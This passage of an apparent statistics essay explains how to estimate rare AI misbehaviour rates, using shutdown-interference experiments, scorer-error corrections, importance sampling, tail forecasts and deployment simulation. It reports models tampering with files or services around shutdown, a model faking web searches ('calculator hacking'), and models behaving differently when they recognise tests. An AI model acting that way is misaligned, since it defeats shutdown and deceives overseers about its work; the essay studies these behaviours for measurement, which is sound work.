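4. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, cut off at 0% and 100%. The full method also shifts the center, here by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

The interval runs from 0.6% to 3.9%. If the researchers had treated the scorer's error rates as exactly known, correcting the ends of the Wilson interval would have given 1.2% to 3.7%.

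About 57% of the variance comes from the 1,000 trials and 42% from the 500 calibration trials without the behavior. The 100 calibration trials with the behavior contribute about 1%, because a small error in sensitivity barely changes a small rate. In this example, Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing the labeling work gives a ratio of about ten trials without the behavior to one with it.

In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few rates. However, they tested rates in steps of five percentage points, so they tested none between 0% and 5%. The imaginary wrong verdict also has a large effect in that range. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 calibration trials without the behavior, the method still assumes a false-positive rate of 1/102, which cancels almost all of an observed rate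 of 1%. That caution is reasonable, since 100 correct verdicts are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3%.

The same problem arose in a well-known medical survey in 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19 and 50 tests were positive. The researchers' revised analysis gave an interval for prevalence of 0.7% to 1.8%, which *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) compares with a Bayesian interval of 0.3% to 2.1%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allows for more uncertainty in the test's errors and reports 0.09% to 3.51%. Because so few tests were positive, much of the dispute over the results was about a false-positive rate of one or two percent.

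*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three sources of uncertainty to calculate the maximum number of flags that would still support a claim that a rate is below some limit. In the example, the maximum in 1,000 trials is 40 flags for "below 5%" and 24 for "below 3%", so 30 flags support only the first claim. When trials share prompts or scenarios, a bootstrap can resample whole groups of related trials and draw new scorer error rates each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model that judged whether two reviewers had made similar comments.

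All these corrections assume that the scorer makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and in the experiment. Lee and colleagues show that the calibration set may contain a much larger share of positive cases than the experiment, which helps because researchers usually have to collect examples of a rare behavior elsewhere. But the examples must be about as hard to recognize as the real cases. MagicSchool's improved scorers caught all 570 of its staged severe failures, which staff had deliberately made unambiguous. Rohlfs and colleagues rightly treat this as a check on severe cases and don't use it to estimate sensitivity for ordinary ones.

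Correcting for the scorer's errors sometimes gives a less precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods, and their formula implies that, at a true rate of 1%, the correction is more precise only if the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are each at least about 99%, even with unlimited trials. Roughly, the scorer's error rate must be below the rate it is measuring.

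### The audit in *Instrumental Choices*

A rare behavior produces few flags, so people can often read them all and remove the false positives, rather than estimate how many there are.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the 86 positive trials, which comprised 84 identified by the scoring program and two Kimi K2.6 trials added by hand. In one of the two, Kimi edited a file to unblock the official procedure. In the other, it stopped a background service to make the official handoff tool work. The reviewing models saw the commands, their results and the tested model's ordinary text, but not its reasoning. They found evidence of a shortcut in all but three trials.

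The three exceptions all came from the task in which a machine is about to shut down. Two were trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the official procedure blocked. Claude had kept to the official tools and declined to tamper with the shutdown, but its commands for reading files contained a word that the scoring program associated with writing. In the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro had moved an official file, which set off a check for forgery.

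| Result | Published count | Without the three exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 86 of 1,680 (5.1%) | 83 of 1,680 (4.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 of 168 (16.7%) | 27 of 168 (16.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 0 of 168 |
| Official procedure blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) | 35 of 210 (16.7%) |

Removing the three mistakes hardly changes the overall rate, but it reduces Claude Sonnet 4.6's count from two to zero, matching the two models that never took a shortcut. Three mistakes among roughly 1,600 trials without a shortcut is a false-positive rate of only 0.2%, yet it was enough to account for one model's entire published rate. The researchers kept the original counts in their main results and listed the exceptions separately, so readers can make this correction themselves.

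People have not validated the reviewing models' judgments in the audit, and Kimi K2.6 was both a reviewer and one of the tested models. More importantly, an audit of positives can't find cases that the scoring program missed. The two added cases are a reason to check the 1,594 trials still scored as negative. But the benchmark had already marked both added runs as invalid, so they are weak evidence of how many cases the program might have missed among runs that looked normal.

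### How many negatives to read

A fuller audit would work as follows:

1. Gather every flagged trial and a random sample of the unflagged ones.
2. Mix them together and remove the scorer's verdicts and, where possible, the models' names.
3. Have at least two people judge each trial by the written scoring rule, and settle their disagreements.
4. Multiply the share of missed cases in the sample by the total number of unflagged trials, and add the result to the confirmed positives.

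If the sample contains no missed cases, the rule of three limits the missed share to about 3/m, where *m* is the number of negatives read, so limiting it to 1% takes about 300 readings. When the sample is a large part of all the negatives, the limit is a little lower, because fewer unread trials remain. For the 1,594 negatives in *Instrumental Choices*, the 95% limits would be:

| Negatives read, none missed | Most cases that could be missing | Highest overall rate | Lowest sensitivity |
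|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 7.6% | 65% |
| 300 | 14 | 5.8% | 86% |
| 600 | 6 | 5.3% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5.1% | 97% |

The last two columns take the 83 confirmed cases as given. If someone read 100 negatives and found no missed cases, the benchmark could still have missed half as many cases as it found. Reading 300 is a sensible minimum, and at five minutes each it would take one person 25 hours. If those 300 contained two missed cases, the best estimate would be about 11 missed cases among all the negatives, with a range of roughly 3 to 38.

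Researchers can search more efficiently by sorting the negatives with a second scorer that flags anything faintly suspicious. They then read most of the suspicious group and a random sample of the rest, and weight each group by its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that this is valid even if the sorting is poor, because the guarantee comes from random sampling within each group. A good second scorer will find more of the missed cases but won't do much to lower the limit for the unsuspicious group, which depends on how many of those trials people read.

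An audit report should give the counts of correct flags, false flags, missed cases and correct negatives. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of harmful answers, had experts check 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These rates match 10 and 26 responses out of all 270. False positives are usually divided by the number of safe responses, and false negatives by the number of harmful ones. Calculated that way, the published results imply error rates of about 13% for both. The study describes its rates of harmful answers as lower bounds. That is fair for the whole sample, in which about 72% of responses were harmful, but a scorer with both error rates at about 13% would overstate any true rate below 50%.

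### False differences between models

Scorer errors don't cancel in a comparison unless they are equally common in both models. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1%, and a scorer catches 90% of cases from each. If its specificity is 99.5% for the first model and 98% for the second, the observed rates will be about 1.4% and 2.9%. With 1,000 trials per model, that is about 14 events against 29, and a score test gives a p-value of 0.02. More trials would make this false difference look more convincing.

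Such gaps can arise from harmless habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positives came from the way it wrote its file-reading commands, and a model that wrote them differently would have had none. A language-model scorer might react to a model's tone, or miss sabotage more often in very long transcripts.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where the true difference between two models is known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. When Mistral Large, one of two language models used as scorers, scored the answers, the uncorrected results put Gemma 12.7 points behind (interval 7.9 to 17.3). A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for Gemma and Qwen put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points.

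Fiedler measures scorer quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate calibration sets for the two models, along with a method that relies less on a poor scorer, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to 14.9 points. A program that checks files will usually be far more accurate than these scorers, so errors this large should be unusual in tests like the shutdown experiments. But the rates in those tests are so low that an error of one or two points is enough to mislead.

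Researchers should therefore estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and report J for each with an interval. For rare behaviors, reading every positive from both models corrects for unequal false positives but not for unequal sensitivity. If the scorer catches 90% of one model's cases and 60% of the other's, equal true rates will still produce a measured ratio of 1.5. The sample of negatives therefore has to include enough trials from each model to estimate its sensitivity.

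The scorer must also stay the same throughout a comparison. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's scorers, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the quality of the product's answers had not really dropped. A team that compares a new model with last year's published rate should rescore the old transcripts with the current scorer, which is one more reason to keep them.

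## Estimate rates too low to count directly

Even with a perfect scorer, counting becomes expensive when a behavior occurs less than about once in 1,000 trials. The standard error of a rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about

relative standard error = 1/√(np)

where *np* is the expected number of events. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100 events, which means a million trials if the rate is one in 10,000. At the average cost of a trial in *Instrumental Choices*, 18 cents, that would be $180,000. For a rate of one in 100,000 it takes ten million trials, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

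A team that only needs the order of magnitude can run fewer trials. Ten events in 100,000 trials give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.005% to 0.018%, but that many trials still cost $18,000 per condition. At a rate of one in a million, a team would need about 10 million trials to see ten events, which would cost $1.8 million per condition, more than almost any team could afford.

### Importance sampling

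One way around the cost is to sample from a *proposal model*, a modified version of the tested model that shows the behavior more often, and then correct for the modification. Each output gets a weight:

weight = (probability under the tested model)/(probability under the proposal model)

The estimated rate is the total weight of the outputs that show the behavior, divided by the number of outputs. In this invented example, a model can misbehave in two ways:

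| Output | Probability, tested model | Probability, proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 99.99% | 74% | 1.35 |
| First bad reply | 0.008% | 16% | 0.0005 |
| Second bad reply | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

In 500 samples from the proposal model, one would expect 80 of the first bad reply and 50 of the second. The estimate is then

(80 × 0.0005 + 50 × 0.0002)/500 = 0.0001

which is the true rate of 0.01%. The relative standard error is about 8%. Plain counting would need about 1.5 million trials for the same precision, and with only 500 trials it would usually find nothing.

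Real gains are much smaller, because a model can misbehave in countless ways and the weights differ widely. Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their proposal models were altered copies of the tested models, kept close to the originals so that the weights stayed moderate. The advantage was larger for rarer behaviors, such as sycophancy, than for more common ones, such as making up facts.

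The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but a behavior that occurs at a rate of one in 10,000 would not appear at all 37% of the time. They also left requests with no events out of a main comparison, so the remaining reference rates at this level tend to be too high. Some of their published estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low for a direct count to confirm.

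*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) improves on this in two ways. Its method doesn't need examples of the behavior to build the proposal model, and it was tested on more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established independently, some as low as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens (words or word fragments) and its probability was below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even with the training of the proposal model included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That margin is wide, but plain counting would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The tested models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and the presence of a token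 is much easier to define than sabotage.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample without a proposal model. They repeatedly rewrite the end of an output and accept or reject each change, so that the samples drift toward rare outputs. The method found unusually hard-to-read text from a tiny model trained on children's stories. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, however, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

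### How the weights go wrong

Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every bad output that the tested model can. Even so, most estimates can be far too low if the proposal model rarely produces one of those outputs. Suppose the example also includes a third bad reply, with a probability of 0.01% in the tested model but only 0.0001% in the proposal model. The true rate is now 0.02%. In 1,999 out of 2,000 experiments with 500 samples, the third reply will not appear, and the team will report about 0.01%, half the true rate, with a small standard error that gives no warning of the mistake. In the remaining experiment, the reply will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will be about 20%. The estimates are correct only on average across all the experiments.

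Long outputs cause a related problem because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small discrepancies accumulate. Suppose the ratio for each token typically varies by about 5%, independently of the others. By the usual formula, 500 samples then have an effective sample size of about 390 if the outputs are 100 tokens long, about 40 at 1,000 tokens, and less than one at 10,000. A shutdown trial, with its commands, file contents and reasoning, can easily run to thousands of tokens.

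Scorer errors also distort this estimate more than they would an ordinary count. In the example, a bad reply has a weight of 0.0005 or less, while an ordinary reply has a weight of 1.35. Wrongly flagging one ordinary reply among the 500 adds 0.27 percentage points to the estimate, 27 times the true rate. Someone should read every flagged output with a large weight.

### Change the inputs, or restart promising runs

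These methods need the probability of each output, which companies with closed models often don't provide. Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs instead. They choose the input distribution, so they know the probabilities needed for the weights and only have to see the model's answers.

The inputs were school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were heavily clustered: for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, a single value in one problem template accounted for 81% of them. The method learns which values cause failures, tests those values more often, and gives the resulting failures less weight. On that template, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. In another case, where failures were less concentrated, it needed less than four times as many.

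A shutdown experiment could apply the same idea to prompt wordings. Suppose there are 20 wordings, and a pilot suggests that one of them causes most of the interference. The team could give that wording half of the trials instead of a twentieth, and count each of its events as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. Each event from the other 19 wordings would count as 1.9. If the bad wording has a rate of 1% and the others 0.01%, then 10,000 trials give a relative standard error of 26%, compared with 41% for an equal split. An equal split would need 2.6 times as many trials to match that precision. The gain is modest because the other wordings still contribute some of the risk and now have fewer trials.

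Another approach samples only from the original model but spends more effort on runs that look likely to go wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of partly written responses at several checkpoints, group them by how promising they look, and share out the next continuations among the groups. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

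1. Start 100 responses, each with a weight of 1%, and pause them partway.
2. Suppose four look suspicious. Together they carry 4% of the weight.
3. Continue 50 copies drawn from those four, each with a weight of 0.08%, and 50 drawn from the other 96, each with a weight of 1.92%.
4. If five of the suspicious copies end in the behavior and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.08%, or 0.4%.

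The estimate is unbiased however the researchers form the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The 50 suspicious copies descend from four partial responses, so they are clustered trials and the interval should reflect that. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity to judge which responses are promising. This requires access to the model's internals, but a score calculated from the text could be used instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related splitting method that returns fewer false estimates of zero.

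*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates low rates in closed models by moving through prompts in stages of increasing severity and multiplying the probabilities. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of the next batch pass the second and 30% of the one after that pass the last, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The paper applies this method to extremely long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a behavior that comes in degrees, as response length does. The prompts were also artificial token sequences, and the paper presents its probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

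### Extrapolate from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate a different quantity, the highest per-prompt rate among the many thousands of prompts a model will receive. A developer with 1,000 test prompts can measure the highest rate among them, but the highest rate among 100,000 prompts of the same kind will probably be larger.

They convert each per-prompt rate *p* into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p)

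which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(share of prompts above the score) ≈ a × score + b

This is a straight line, so they fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer prompts.

In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line puts the rate that one prompt in 100 exceeds at 0.01%, and the rate that one in 1,000 exceeds at 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Continuing with the same factor gives:

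| Number of prompts | −ln p | Forecast for the highest per-prompt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

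Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's output probabilities but excludes every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt, and the forecasts remained accurate. Another used multiple-choice questions about self-preservation, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. Answering such a question is very different from taking an action such as editing a shutdown script. Across different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), the forecast of the highest probability of the self-preserving answer, or of similar misaligned ones, was off by 5 percentage points on average.

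The line depends on ten prompts, so another evaluation set can give a quite different forecast. The method also assumes that the evaluation prompts and later prompts come from the same population. Even then, a dangerous kind of prompt can be common enough to matter in deployment but too rare to show up in testing. By the rule of three, a kind missing from 1,000 random prompts could still make up 0.3% of the population.

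In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Their analysis separates three sources of error. Random variation in the highest evaluation scores usually makes the forecast too high, a tail that curves instead of following a line can push it either way, and kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation make it too low.

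The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its risks follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in the main experiments. That could help a developer, but it doesn't help an outsider measure an existing model.

Better estimates of per-prompt rates also help. Angell and colleagues fed their importance-sampling estimates into a forecast of the worst rate among unseen prompts and got reliable predictions. However, they split 7,725 rewritten requests at random, which would put rewrites of the same request on both sides of the split and make the task easier than forecasting for new requests. Other researchers fit the tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter shows whether extreme values have a ceiling or keep growing. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns about false positives in such fits and proposes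 preregistered checks, including a test of whether the answer changes with the threshold that defines the tail.

### Deployment simulation

A developer with millions of real conversations can estimate some low rates without these methods. For their OpenAI forecasts, Williams and colleagues cut off each old conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then scored each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and they used the share of replies showing each kind as the forecast of its rate.

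The forecasts and the later real rates, both per 100,000 replies, had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale over 60 pairs of misbehavior and model release. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some misbehaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the general ranking right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the forecasts did.

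The simulation was more useful when rates changed. For disallowed content, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 rate changes of at least 1.5-fold, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 of 13.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation's software and tools, not from a change in what users asked. The software and tools accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

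Realistic simulations are also harder to recognize as tests. A language model asked to tell tests from real use labeled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluation runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a more precise count of its behavior in an obvious test won't help estimate how often that behavior occurs in real use.

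Outsiders can use public conversations instead. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### The lowest rate an audit can detect

OpenAI's preregistered threshold for new kinds of misbehavior, about 0.003%, allows for ten possible kinds and assumes that the audit of about 700,000 conversations would notice any kind with ten cases. The figure comes from three steps:

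1. Divide the 5% chance of error among the ten possible kinds, which leaves 0.5% for each.
2. Find the expected number of cases, λ, at which the chance of seeing nine or fewer is 0.5%. For rare events the count closely follows a Poisson distribution, so this means solving

   e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + ... + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

   The solution is λ = 20.0.
3. Divide by the number of conversations: 20/700,000 = 0.0029%.

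Any kind of misbehavior with a rate of at least 0.0029% would therefore have produced at least ten cases, with a total chance of error of at most 5%.

The ten-case requirement accounts for most of the threshold. If the audit could recognize a new kind from one case, λ would be 5.3 and the threshold 0.0008%. With ten cases still required, assuming one possible new kind instead of ten would lower the threshold only to 0.0022%. If the audit needed 20 cases, the threshold would rise to 0.0048%. The team had only one known example to test the audit on, the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it before release, but one example is thin evidence that ten cases are enough.

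Even a threshold this low permits a lot of misbehavior at ChatGPT's scale. Liu and colleagues cite over 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.0029% of which is more than 70,000. For still rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which would again be importance sampling.

### Shutdown tests on closed models

The models in the shutdown experiments are closed, and each trial takes many steps. That rules out some methods and complicates the rest:

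| Method | Main assumption | Access needed | Multi-step shutdown test on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | Independent trials | Ability to run the model | Yes, down to about one in 1,000 on a modest budget |
| Importance sampling of outputs | The proposal model covers every important way to misbehave | Output probabilities, and usually the model's weights | No |
| Importance sampling of inputs | A few inputs cause most of the events | Ability to run the model | Yes, if wordings or environments vary |
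| Splitting | Early signs predict the behavior | Ability to restart a partial run | Possibly |
| Tail extrapolation | The tail follows a line, and test prompts represent later ones | Accurate per-prompt rates | Yes, but expensive |
| Deployment simulation | Past conversations resemble future ones, and the tools are realistic | Conversation logs and the ability to run the model | Only if the logs contain shutdown requests |

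Angell and colleagues give formulas that extend importance sampling to reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but didn't test them. Weights are unstable in long outputs, which is a good reason to wait for such a test before using the formulas, even for open models.

Extrapolation uses ordinary runs but needs many of them. Running 1,000 wordings 100 times each would cost about $18,000 at 18 cents a trial, and most wordings with rates below 1% would still show no events. The fit uses only the highest rates, so a team could run each wording ten times and continue only with those that produced interference. This saves money but may drop some of the riskier wordings because they happened to produce no interference in those ten runs.

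Splitting suits the shutdown test because every trial has an obvious checkpoint. A team could save the transcript and the state of the machine when the shutdown warning arrives, then run ten continuations from each saved point. This avoids rerunning the maths problems that come before the warning for each continuation. If every saved point gets the same number of continuations, the team doesn't need to weight the results, although the ten continuations from each point form a cluster. With closed models, the saved transcript may lack the model's hidden reasoning, so the team should first check that restarted trials give about the same rate as complete ones.

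Deployment simulation covers realistic situations well, but few users ask a chatbot to accept being shut down. The ShutdownMod study therefore inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. The agent's next command still needs a believable response from files and services that may no longer exist. OpenAI's team had another language model invent these responses for its coding agent, Codex, and asked a third model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. With no extra information, the simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. An outside team would have to build those resources itself, but that should be fairly easy for a recorded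 maths exercise with one shutdown script.
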